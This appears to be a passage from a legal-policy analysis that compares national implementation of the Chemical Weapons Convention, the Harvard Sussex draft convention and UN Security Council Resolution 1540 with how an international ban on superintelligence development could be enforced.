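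The ban on assistance would reach further. Scher and colleagues list specific forms of help, from funding to teaching, whereas the convention bans assistance "in any way". That wording is wide enough to cover the company's money and the data centre in C. But a data-centre owner may not know what a customer is computing, and the article does not specify what a helper must know, so each state has to settle that in its own statute.

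### A weapon defined by its purpose

Germany used chlorine as a weapon at Ypres in 1915, but a treaty cannot sensibly ban it outright because it also purifies drinking water. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided the types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against gas attacks.

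Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, stresses that it covers future weapons as well as known ones, so states need laws that let them prosecute someone who makes a poison nobody had thought of in 1993. The convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, mainly determine what members must declare and how closely inspectors look, and they do not limit the ban.

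The condition about types and quantities helps a prosecutor who has no confession. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. If a man claims to be in the ink business but has ten tonnes of thiodiglycol and no ink customers, a court can infer that he did not intend it for ink.

If an AI treaty copied the criterion, everyone in the example project would probably be acquitted. The engineer wants a coding assistant, which is a peaceful purpose, and the quantity of computation is consistent with that purpose, since companies use enormous training runs to make coding assistants. The danger from chemicals comes mostly from people who mean harm, whereas people who worry about superintelligence are worried about developers who mean well. Scher and colleagues therefore reverse the logic in their draft and presume the purpose from the quantity.

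A purpose test could still be useful for projects too small to cross any computing threshold. For example, a laboratory might keep every run below 10^22 operations while its internal memos describe a plan to discover a training method that leads to superintelligence. A purpose test would cover this laboratory, provided that the police obtained the memos.

### Territory, control and nationality

Article VII turns the promises between states into law for everyone else. Its first paragraph has three parts.

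Part (a) requires each member to prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and organisations such as companies, from doing anything the convention prohibits a state from doing. The prohibition applies on the member's territory and in any other place under its jurisdiction, and the member must enact penal legislation to enforce it. The drafters didn't write a separate list of crimes for individuals, so this legislation must cover everything Article I prohibits states from doing.

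This technique would fix two weaknesses in the MIRI draft. C would have to make it a crime for its data-centre companies to assist a banned project, and could no longer claim that the ban on assistance binds only states. A could not comply merely by having a regulator fine its developers, because the legislation must be penal. But the convention lets each state decide how severe the sentence is, so a member could still choose one too light to allow extradition under most treaties.

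Japan's experience before the convention took effect shows why such legislation is needed. The religious group Aum Shinrikyo built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin, and released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Until that spring, no Japanese statute specifically prohibited making it. Prosecutors charged members who had worked on the plant with preparing for murder, an offence already in the penal code. That charge fit because the group had prepared to kill people, but it would not have covered someone who made sarin for sale or out of curiosity, with no victim in mind.

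Part (b) forbids a member to "permit in any place under its control" any activity that the convention prohibits to states. Control is a matter of fact, so the duty covers places a state controls without legal title, such as territory its army occupies. Sims reads "not permit" as requiring states to actively prevent these activities. On his reading, C would be in breach if it passed a perfect statute but never checked what its data centres were running.

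Part (c) requires a member to extend its penal law to prohibited activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". If the engineer moved to state D, which has no AI law, and started a new project there, B would need a statute that made her work a crime. This would be true even though D allowed the work, because the convention does not make the duty depend on local law.

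The duty would still leave gaps. A company is not a natural person, so A would have no duty to punish the company itself for a project it carried out entirely in D, though A's law would have to cover any managers who were its nationals. The duty would also not cover foreign residents. Someone who has lived in B for thirty years on a foreign passport could go to D for the duration of a training run, and B would have no duty to prosecute. The engineer could also change her nationality, after which B's duty would cover only what she had done before.

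Even for its own citizen, B's duty is only to have a law that applies to her. B's police cannot arrest her in D, and D has no reason to send her back. In practice, she cannot safely go home or visit any country that would extradite her to B. This might strongly deter a scientist with family in B, but it would probably be a weak deterrent for someone who expected superintelligence to remake the world within a few years.

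Paragraph 2 of Article VII requires members to cooperate and to give one another "the appropriate form of legal assistance". In the example, C would have to help B obtain the records of the training run, and A would have to help it obtain the company's emails. Because every member must have much the same offence, C could hardly object that the conduct was lawful there. But the paragraph doesn't mention extradition, and a government can argue about what assistance is appropriate. It also gives no guidance on who should try the engineer if A, B and C all want to, or if each would prefer that one of the others did. Sims urged members in 2003 to close the gaps between their jurisdictions before terrorists exploited them.

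### How many members passed the law

In the convention's first years, most members had not done what Article VII requires. By February 2003, according to Sims, only 42 states, 28 per cent of the membership, had legislation covering all the key areas. Eleven of the 86 governments that answered a questionnaire had no legislation enforcing any of the obligations in Article I. Members met that spring to review the convention and agreed to draw up two action plans, one on national laws and one on recruiting new members. Spence (2005), in *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*, thought the plans might serve as a model for the treaty against biological weapons.

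Since 2013 the OPCW has measured progress against seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state with no declarable chemical plants. They are definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, the extension of penal law to nationals abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a national authority to deal with the OPCW. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 members had reported an implementing law as of 31 July 2025, and 130 of those laws covered all seven measures. The other 27 members had either reported that they had no law or reported nothing.

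| Members that reported | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| any implementing law | 142 | 166 |
| a law covering all initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| a full definition of chemical weapons | 123 | 148 |
| full rules on reporting transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals | 103 | 136 |
| a full legal basis for regulations | 95 | 142 |
| penal law that fully reaches nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |

The number of members whose laws cover their nationals abroad has grown more slowly than any other figure in the table. Nine more members had partial provisions in 2025, which leaves 52 that had reported none. At least 25 of those 52 had passed an implementing law but had not extended it to nationals abroad. Growth may look slower than it was, because the OPCW has no separate figure for partial provisions in 2013 and may have counted some of them as full. Legal tradition probably plays a part too. Many European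 codes apply to citizens abroad by default, while countries with a British legal heritage generally punish only acts committed at home, unless the legislature provides otherwise.

Governments supplied all these figures themselves. In 2025, 136 members replied to the OPCW's request for an update, and it generally left the status of the others unchanged. Some governments reported less legislation than they had before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. A number of governments told the OPCW that they did not know all of their own legislation on the subject. The OPCW follows up on contradictions, but the totals could still be too high or too low. They also count statutes, not enforcement, so a country with a good law counts as a success even if its police do not know about it.

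The count has since changed slightly. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) reported 131 members with all the initial measures, 36 with some and 26 with none on record. The Marshall Islands is probably the reason. Three of its members of parliament visited The Hague in July 2025 under a programme for states close to legislating, and the country adopted its law that September.

The OPCW mostly uses visits, model texts and reminders to get members to pass the required laws. In the year to February 2026 it reviewed draft laws for five governments and held conferences in Namibia and Sri Lanka for countries with incomplete legislation. Of the 27 members without a reported law, 25 had a draft at some stage in 2025, but some drafts had been stuck for years, and only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's letter. Article XII allows members to suspend a state's rights under the convention if it ignores a request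 to correct a breach. They did this to Syria in 2021 over chemical attacks and undeclared weapons, but they have not done it to any state for failing to pass a law.

This record is tolerable for chemical weapons. Most states without a law are small and have little chemical industry, so a would-be poisoner who moved there would have to bring equipment and raw materials. But an AI project can be run from a hotel room if the chips are elsewhere. Under a treaty that copied Article VII and had the same record, the engineer could still move to any of 27 member states without a law after 28 years, as well as to states that never joined.

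### The additions to Schedule 1

Schedule 1 lists the chemicals with the least peaceful use, such as sarin. It did not include Novichoks, a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents, when attackers used one in 2018 to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. In November 2019 the members agreed to add Novichok agents and some other compounds. The changes took effect for all members on 7 June 2020, without ratification.

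National law was slower to change, and five years later the changes had legal effect in only 82 of the 193 members. Another 12 had begun the process. The other 99 had not amended their law or had not told the OPCW whether they had. This last group includes every member with no implementing law. The changes had taken effect in 21 of the 29 members that the OPCW groups as Western European and other states, but in only 13 of the 52 in Africa.

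Much of the delay depends on how a country wrote its law. The OPCW found four methods. Some states copied the convention's schedules into a statute, some into regulations, and some into a general list of controlled goods. These states must amend their own lists whenever the schedules change, although officials can usually amend a regulation faster than parliament can amend a statute. Other states referred directly to the schedules in the convention, and in some of those countries the changes applied automatically.

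The purpose test limits the harm done by outdated schedules. A person who makes a Novichok in order to kill someone is making a chemical weapon, whether or not his country's statute lists it. An outdated list mostly weakens the rules on licences, declarations and exports. Outdated statutes would do more harm under the MIRI draft, because its working limits are numbers and categories of research that officials can change with immediate effect for thirty days. If states copied the numbers into their statutes and updated them as slowly as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have updated their schedules, a limit lowered in 2030 would still be missing from many criminal codes in 2035. Developers there could lawfully carry out runs that the treaty had banned.

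### The American statute and Carol Bond

Congress implemented the convention in 1998. Section 229 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for any person to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to threaten to use one. It is also a crime to help someone else do any of these things, or to attempt or conspire to do them. The penalty can be any number of years in prison and, if someone dies, life imprisonment or death. The section covers conduct in the United States and by American nationals anywhere. It goes beyond the treaty by also covering crimes against Americans abroad and against US government property. The section uses the immigration-law definition of "national", which apparently doesn't include companies.

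Congress copied the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word. A toxic chemical is anything that can harm people or animals through its chemical action, and it is a weapon unless the person who has it intends a peaceful purpose. The Supreme Court considered this definition sixteen years later, in a case that arose from a love affair.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs, on Amazon. Over several months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. Haynes usually noticed them and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. The local police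 did little. Postal inspectors filmed Bond at the mailbox, and federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014) all nine justices agreed that the chemical weapons conviction could not stand. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that Congress normally leaves ordinary assaults to the states, and that courts should not read a federal statute to cover them without a clear indication that Congress meant it to. He found none in section 229. Because the statute defined "chemical weapon" so broadly, he gave weight to the term's ordinary meaning, which does not include an irritant on a doorknob. He wrote that the government's reading would have created a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime",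 under which a parent who considered pouring vinegar into a neglected goldfish tank would be committing a serious federal crime.

The other three justices thought the majority had rewritten the statute. Justice Scalia argued that its text plainly covered Bond, and that Congress had no constitutional power to apply it to her. His opinion raised the question of whether a treaty can give Congress authority it would otherwise lack. The court had held that it can in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about migratory birds, and the majority in *Bond* avoided the question.

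An AI statute would face less constitutional risk on that point, because training runs on expensive chips are plainly part of interstate and foreign commerce, which Congress may regulate without a treaty. In Bond's case, the government told the lower courts that it was not relying on the commerce power.

The court's reading of the definition is more of a warning. Diplomats can write broadly because they expect governments to apply the text with common sense. When a legislature copies the words into a criminal code, a prosecutor somewhere will eventually apply them literally, and a judge may then narrow them in ways nobody planned. A federal crime of "materially advancing toward superintelligence", the MIRI draft's phrase, would invite the same treatment. The engineer's lawyer would argue that no ordinary person calls a coding assistant superintelligence, and *Bond* would be his best authority.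 He would have much less room for that argument if the crime were called unauthorised training and defined by a number of operations.

Section 229 survived, and it works well enough in cases closer to its purpose. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an Ohio man who had made ricin, a poison listed in Schedule 1, and kept it in a friend's freezer. In 2020 a Missouri man pleaded guilty to attempting to acquire a chemical weapon after he tried to buy dimethylmercury, a highly toxic liquid, from a seller on the dark web. He was sentenced to twelve years, though he never obtained the poison. The AI equivalent would be an engineer who tried to rent an illegal cluster from an undercover agent.

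### British law, and suspects out of reach

The British Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime, punishable by life imprisonment, to use, develop, produce, possess or help to transfer a chemical weapon, or to engage in military preparations intending to use one. It is a separate offence to build or alter premises intending them to be used to produce chemical weapons. The equivalent in an AI law would be fitting out a data centre for a banned run, which is more visible than the run itself.

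The Act covers conduct "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere". Outside the country, it binds British nationals and, going beyond what the convention requires, companies incorporated in Britain. If A had a law like this, it could prosecute the company in the example for a project located wholly in D and, if the company were convicted, seize its assets in A.

Sims describes how campaigners also insisted, during the public consultation in 1995, that working for the government should never be an excuse. The result was section 37, which applies the Act to public servants, including defence scientists and soldiers, on the same terms as everyone else. Australia and Canada had already bound their own governments in similar terms. An AI treaty would need such a clause even more, because a state that had banned private development might be tempted to continue the work in a military laboratory.

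British prosecutors have used the Act mostly at home. Sims mentions charges under it after police reported traces of ricin in a north London flat in 2003. Later tests found no ricin, and the only conviction from the trial, in 2005, was for conspiracy to cause a public nuisance. In 2010 a court sentenced Ian Davison, a white supremacist from County Durham, to ten years for producing ricin. In 2015 Mohammed Ali of Liverpool, who told the jury he had been curious, received eight years for trying to buy ricin online from an undercover FBI agent.

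There appears to be no well-known case, in Britain or elsewhere, of a state convicting one of its nationals of making or supplying chemical weapons abroad under the law that Article VII(1)(c) requires. No international body keeps a register of such trials, so an obscure case may exist. The clause may also have deterred people, which court records would not show.

The nearest well-known example, the Dutch case against Frans van Anraat, was prosecuted under older law. Van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s, and Iraq made mustard gas with it. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he was soon free and moved to Iraq. He returned to the Netherlands in 2003. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes, and after two appeals his sentence was sixteen and a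 half years. Prosecutors could use the law of war because Iraq had dropped the gas on people. If Iraq had only stored it, there would have been no war crime for him to assist. The convention's clause would now make the supply itself a crime. An AI treaty would need to do the same, because prosecuting someone after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it.

The Salisbury poisoning exposes a more serious weakness in Article VII, which obliges a member state to have the law but does not oblige its prosecutors to consider a case. British prosecutors charged three Russians, whom the British government identified as military intelligence officers, with offences that included using and possessing Novichok contrary to the 1996 Act. Britain had jurisdiction over a crime on its own soil, but the suspects were in Russia, whose constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. Russia is a member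 of the convention, so its law must cover what its nationals do abroad, but it denies any involvement and has tried nobody. The nationality clause works worst when the suspect's own government sent him, and in this case it added little to the diplomatic pressure on Russia.

### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

The Harvard Sussex Program, a joint project of Harvard University and the University of Sussex on chemical and biological weapons, had proposed a remedy for this weakness more than twenty years earlier. In August 1996, its *International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1996) called for a new convention that would make it a crime under international law for any individual to knowingly take part in developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or using these weapons. With advice from an international group of lawyers, the Program wrote a complete text of the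 convention, which it published in December 1998 in its *CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998).

In *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2003), Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, and Julian Perry Robinson, a chemical weapons specialist at Sussex, gave the reason for punishing individuals. They pointed out that any biological or chemical weapon results from the decisions of particular people, whether officials, suppliers, experts or terrorists, while the existing conventions dealt mainly with states and only to a limited degree with individuals.

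Besides making and using the weapons, the draft criminalized ordering or directing the work, giving substantial assistance, and threatening to use a weapon. Each offence had to be committed knowingly. Under an AI version, the engineer would be guilty if she knew that the run exceeded the limit, whatever she hoped the finished model would do. The data-centre manager in C would be guilty if he knew what he was hosting. Each state would decide the sentence.

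The larger change was in jurisdiction. Every member would have had to establish jurisdiction over offences on its territory and by its nationals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already required. It could also have included stateless residents. It would have had to cover offences intended to harm or coerce it or its citizens, attacks in which one of its nationals was a victim, and any intentional use of these weapons against people, whatever their nationality. A state that found a suspect on its territory would have had to extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. The *Bulletin* noted that conventions on aircraft hijacking and on crimes against diplomats already imposed the same duty.

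*A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004), which shares its title with the 2003 paper, defends this reach on the ground that some crimes are so dangerous or abhorrent to everyone that all states have the right and the responsibility to combat them. Anyone who accepts that superintelligence threatens everyone could apply the same argument to it. But nearly all governments had already renounced chemical and biological weapons when the programme made its case. Governments have no such agreement about large training runs, and a country that regarded them as ordinary business would see the trial of its engineers abroad as an attack on its industry.

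For the example project, the rule about presence would matter most after the engineer had left home. Suppose she is a citizen of D, did the work there, and flies to B for a conference. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's formula, B would have no duty towards her, because she is not its national and did not act on its soil. Under the Harvard Sussex formula, B would have to arrest her if the evidence justified it, and then extradite or prosecute her, so she could travel safely only among countries outside the treaty.

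Under the draft, acting in an official capacity or on a superior's orders would have been no defence. It would therefore have applied to the people most likely to develop chemical weapons on a large scale, who have usually been state employees. Had it been in force, the Salisbury suspects would have risked arrest in every member state they entered, not only in countries willing to send them to Britain.

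OPCW investigators have identified the Syrian armed forces under Bashar al-Assad as users of chemical weapons in four reports, the latest in January 2026, and the Islamic State in one. The convention does not oblige any other member to try the officers responsible if they enter its territory. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in 2023 over the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus, under France's own laws on crimes against humanity and war crimes. France's highest court annulled the warrant in July 2025 because Assad was a serving head of state when the judges issued it, and therefore immune. A treaty clause that removes the defence of official capacity doesn't necessarily remove this immunity, which prevents a foreign court from starting the trial. An AI treaty meant to cover sitting presidents would have to waive the immunity explicitly.

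No government ever brought the Harvard Sussex text to a formal treaty negotiation. It had some official sympathy, and in 2002 Britain included a convention of this kind among its ideas for strengthening the ban on biological weapons. The reasons it went no further have to be inferred. One objection at the time was that it left out nuclear weapons, which are at least as horrible. Its defenders replied that it only extended two existing bans from states to individuals, and that no comparable treaty outlawed nuclear weapons. The provision on officials was probably a greater obstacle. Governments had just argued bitterly over whether the International Criminal Court could try their soldiers and ministers, and the United States, which had signed the court's statute in 2000, announced in 2002 that it would not ratify it.

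The political case also weakened in April 2004, when the Security Council ordered all states, in Resolution 1540, to pass laws barring terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments that had worried mainly about groups like Aum Shinrikyo now had much of what they wanted, without exposing their own officials to arrest abroad.

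## Security Council Resolution 1540, a duty imposed without a treaty

Resolution 1540 obliges every member of the United Nations to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. The fifteen states on the Security Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004. It bound all 191 members the UN then had, including those that had stayed out of the weapons treaties, without any of them having to sign or ratify it. A ban on superintelligence imposed this way would be harder to escape. Under a treaty, the engineer can move to state D, which never joined, but under a resolution like this one, almost any country she moved to would have the same duty to stop her. The main exception would be Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a UN member.

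### How fifteen states bound the rest

States accept the Council's authority when they join the UN. In Article 25 of the Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and Chapter VII lets it order measures once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. For decades the Council used these powers to respond to particular crises, for example by imposing sanctions on one government until it changed its behaviour. Lawyers usually count Resolution 1373, adopted in 2001 on terrorism, as the first to impose general duties on all states with no end date. Resolution 1540 followed the same pattern.

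The resolution began with a request by US President Bush in September 2003, which became more urgent a few months later when a network selling nuclear technology was exposed. The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) records an open debate six days before the vote, in which Pakistan's ambassador complained that the permanent members had negotiated the draft for five months. Six governments without a seat on the Council had asked for the debate. More than a quarter of the UN's members wanted to speak, so the chairman asked each to keep to four minutes.

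The United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004) reproduces the text of the resolution, which opens by affirming that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". This finding, which Chapter VII requires, does not depend on any particular country, group or event.

### What states must do

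The first three operative paragraphs are binding because in them the Council "decides" what states shall do. In most of the later paragraphs, it only "calls upon" states to act, which lawyers usually read as a strong request.

Under paragraph 1, states may not support non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-State actors from doing these things, attempting them, taking part as an accomplice, or assisting or financing them. Paragraph 3 requires states to account for and guard sensitive materials, police their borders against smugglers and brokers, check the end users of exports, and control the funds and transport services that support those exports.

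Paragraph 2 filled a gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention already had a penal clause, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds governments and does not require them to punish a private person who builds a bomb. Paragraph 2 does not require the laws to be criminal, however. The resolution mentions penalties only in paragraph 3, for export offences, and allows them to be "criminal or civil". The French and British ambassadors spoke of criminalizing the conduct, so the sponsors evidently expected prison sentences, but the French ambassador also stressed that each state could define the penalties. The MIRI draft leaves the same choice open.

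If a resolution on AI copied paragraph 2 but replaced the weapons with superintelligence, "finance" would cover the company's investors and "assist" would cover the data centre in C, which the MIRI draft does not clearly cover. But the resolution would only order B to pass a law, and the engineer would be free to carry on until B's parliament did so.

The Council also left out any list of forbidden items. South Africa's ambassador warned that without one, states would interpret the controls differently, and that rules on dual-use materials could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. Peru and Pakistan made similar complaints. In response, the Council called on states, in paragraph 6 of the final text, to draw up their own lists. An AI resolution that only named superintelligence would leave each government to decide which training runs counted. To prevent that, the resolution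 would have to set the limits in its text or in an annex.

### A company with a government's permission

The UN Security Council's *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-State actor in a footnote as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A scientist in a government weapons laboratory therefore falls outside the ban. All five permanent members had nuclear weapons and could vote for the resolution without giving any up.

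A private company that works with a government's permission is a harder case. On a narrow reading, a company acts under a state's authority only when it works on the state's behalf, as a defence contractor does. On a wide reading, a licence is sufficient authority. In the debate, the American ambassador described non-State actors as "those not authorized by the State", which favours the wide reading. On that reading, if A licensed the training run in the example, the ban would not cover the company or its engineer. Since the authority of "any State" is enough, B and C would have no duty under the resolution to stop them either, although neither had licensed anything.

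The word "lawful" limits this somewhat. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot lawfully authorise a firm to make nerve gas for war, so the firm would presumably still count as a non-State actor. The same would be true of an AI firm if A had joined a treaty that banned the run. Otherwise A's licence would be lawful, and a resolution modelled on 1540 would apply to people who work without any government's approval, such as a start-up with smuggled chips, but not to the large laboratories that advocates of a ban worry about most.

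Most AI companies have no licence to train models, because few countries require one, and being free to train them is not obviously the same as acting under the state's authority. Under the copied definition, a government would therefore probably have to either license its laboratories or prohibit them. This would be an advance, since a licence can carry conditions, but a government that wanted to protect its industry could license every applicant.

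State-backed laboratories raise a worse problem. Paragraph 1 bans support for non-State actors, but a government that sponsors a laboratory can reply that the laboratory acts under its authority, and this defence is stronger when the sponsorship is open. Several governments saw this weakness in 2004. South Africa objected that the draft ignored proliferation by states. India's ambassador insisted that states "cannot be absolved of accountability" merely because the proliferators were private, and Pakistan's ambassador conceded that states seeking weapons had often used non-State actors to get them.

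### Terrorist purposes, and acts abroad

The ban in paragraph 2 applies "in particular for terrorist purposes". This phrase emphasises terrorism without limiting the ban to it, so a state that punished only terrorists would not fully comply. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, points out that the resolution does not rely on any definition of "terrorist", a term governments have never agreed how to define. A prosecutor whose national law followed paragraph 2 would not have to prove why a defendant wanted a biological weapon. A ban that does not depend on motive is also more useful for AI, since most developers have no wish to hurt anyone.

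The emphasis on terrorism may still have affected how governments treat the resolution. Spain's ambassador told the Council that the resolution's context was "none other than the global fight against terrorism". A country that thinks it is an unlikely target could easily decide that other laws are more urgent.

The resolution has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to punish nationals for what they do abroad. Paragraph 2 requires laws against "any non-State actor" without specifying a place, so B could comply with a statute that applied only within B. Someone could argue that a law is not "effective" if citizens can escape it by going abroad, but many criminal statutes apply only within a state's territory, and the sponsors had promised not to dictate the content of national laws. The committee that monitors the resolution records whether a state's export controls apply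 outside its territory, but no express rule requires them to.

In theory the omission matters less here than in a treaty, because D is bound as well. If every state enforced its own law at home, no state would need to prosecute its citizens for acts abroad. In practice some states have no such law, and the resolution does little about these cases. Paragraph 8 only calls on states to cooperate against trafficking, as far as their own laws allow, and no paragraph mentions extradition or a duty to prosecute.

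### The 1540 Committee and what it counts

The Council created a committee of all fifteen of its members to monitor how states carry out the resolution, at first for two years. It has renewed the committee's mandate several times, most recently in 2022, when Resolution 2663 extended it to the end of November 2032. The committee decides by consensus. Its Group of Experts keeps a matrix for each country, a table that lists the measures the resolution requires alongside the national laws that seem to meet them. The experts fill it in from the state's reports and public sources.

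The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) reported in November 2025 that 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted at least one report. Thirty-nine states had also submitted voluntary plans for improving their laws. The 185 can include states that reported only planned measures or admitted to having no law at all. The briefing gives no total for states that have passed the laws required by paragraph 2. In 2011 the Committee counted 140 states with legislation against proliferation, up from 65 in 2006, but its counts did not measure whether states enforced the laws.

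Export controls appear to lag behind. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, describes a March 2026 forum of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. By then, six of the association's eleven members had enacted national export control legislation. The Council had made such controls compulsory almost 22 years earlier. Some of the other five may control a few items through customs law.

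No state seems to have been punished for missing laws. In 2004 the British representative said during the debate that the resolution authorised no enforcement against any state, and that enforcement would require a new Council decision. The Council is not known to have made such a decision over missing laws. The Committee relies instead on advice, training and offers of help. Forty-six states and twenty organisations have offered assistance, and the Committee received five new requests for it in 2025. The 1540 Committee says it has also agreed to circulate examples of laws from different regions and legal systems, which should help small justice ministries that would otherwise have to draft from scratch.

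Better figures may come from a full review that the Committee must complete by December 2027. It has begun updating the matrices and asked governments to send new information by the end of May 2026. It is preparing the review without a chair. In March, only six of the nine expert posts were filled, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from an independent organisation that follows the Council. Russia wants the experts to work under the Committee's strict direction, while the United States wants looser oversight. Any member can block an expert's proposal by objecting. The UK Government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* says that "unwarranted objections" have kept the experts away from events where they could advise governments.

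The 1540 Committee has no chair because of an unrelated dispute over Iran sanctions. Council members agree on the chairs of all their committees as one package, and China and Russia refuse to include the Iran sanctions committee, which they consider defunct and Western members consider revived. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that the Council's president, who changes every month, has meanwhile carried out only urgent tasks for the committees. Some members apparently fear that letting the committees work normally would reduce the pressure to settle the dispute. The Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies* (2026) records that on 19 August the ten elected members and five about to join protested that the delay was the longest in the Council's history.

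The Committee still did useful work in this period, taking part in 26 events for governments in 2025 and publishing its first technical guide, on export controls. An eight-month gap does little harm when the rules change slowly, but it would do more in an AI regime, where a committee might have to adjust the limits on training runs. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, the computation needed to reach a given ability would roughly halve in eight months.

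### May the Council legislate?

Pakistan, which had a vote, and India, which did not, argued most fully against the Council's method. Munir Akram, the Pakistani ambassador, said that existing treaties already required most of the necessary laws and that sovereign states should negotiate any improvements as equals. He thought it wrong to entrust non-proliferation to a body in which five states kept nuclear weapons and could veto any action. He accepted that terrorists might seek such weapons, but denied that the danger was imminent and concluded that it was not a threat to the peace in the Charter's sense. He also feared that Chapter VII, together with a phrase about combating threats "by all means", could later be used to justify force.

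India's ambassador, Vijay Nambiar, agreed that the matter was urgent but worried that the Council was taking on "new and wider powers of legislation" and weakening the General Assembly. He asked who would monitor the monitors. He warned that India would not accept norms from outside on matters that belonged to its parliament.

Supporters hardly denied that the Council was making law. Spain's ambassador described it as "legislating for the entire international community" and thought this made consensus and wide consultation desirable. Algeria held that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but that an urgent danger justified an exception when there were no binding rules. Singapore would have preferred a treaty but pointed out that negotiating one could take years. France answered the complaint about sovereignty by saying that the Council set the goals and left states to choose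 the means. New Zealand backed the draft as a stopgap and wanted work on a treaty to begin at once.

The sponsors made concessions to win over doubtful states. China had them delete a reference to interdiction (intercepting suspect cargoes), and others got them to mention disarmament. According to Arms Control Today (2004), two changes were meant to satisfy Pakistan. One limited a call to carry out arms control treaties to states that had already joined them. The other made clear that the resolution applied only to the future, which protected Pakistan from pressure over the smuggling network run by its own scientist. Pakistan voted in favour, but on the day of the vote Akram repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", as the UN Security Council's record shows, and declared that Pakistan would accept no inspection of its nuclear sites.

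Lawyers have continued to argue over whether the Council had this power. Gabriël Oosthuizen and Elizabeth Wilmshurst explain in a Chatham House paper that the Council could lay down binding rules because it had first found a threat to the peace. In the *American Journal of International Law* in 2005, Stefan Talmon accepted that the Council may legislate, within limits such as proportionality. Daniel Joyner argued in the *Leiden Journal of International Law* in 2007 that the Council had gone beyond its role in the UN system.

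The defenders have the stronger legal argument, if only because states have acted as though the resolution were valid. No court has a general power to review the Council's decisions, and 185 governments have reported to a committee whose authority some of them once doubted. The critics have the stronger argument about implementation. Brazil asked the sponsors to respect the independence of national legislatures, and that independence limits what a resolution can achieve. The Council can order a state to pass a law, but the state's parliament can vote the bill down or never find time for it.

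### What a resolution on superintelligence would need

The Council would first have to find that the development of superintelligence, or uncontrolled training runs, threatened the peace. The Charter sets no test for this. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace, so the threat need not be military.

Persuading the Council's members would be harder than satisfying the law. In 2004, supporters of Resolution 1540 could point to the sarin attack in Tokyo, the anthrax letters in the United States and Osama bin Laden's statement that acquiring nuclear weapons was a duty. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and experts disagree about how dangerous it would be. *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (Mishra, 2025) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that AI poses grave risks if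 left unregulated. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes calls for more international scrutiny at that month's UN meetings. Debate alone creates no duties, however, and the Council is not known to have found that AI development is a threat to the peace.

It would also need to avoid a veto, which has become difficult even on weapons. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran, although eleven members voted for it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. All five permanent members could support Resolution 1540 because it restrained others, whereas a resolution that stopped large training runs would restrain leading companies in the United States and China. The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Russia has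 fewer such companies to protect, but it could demand something unrelated in return for its vote, and the dispute over committee chairs suggests it would be willing to wait.

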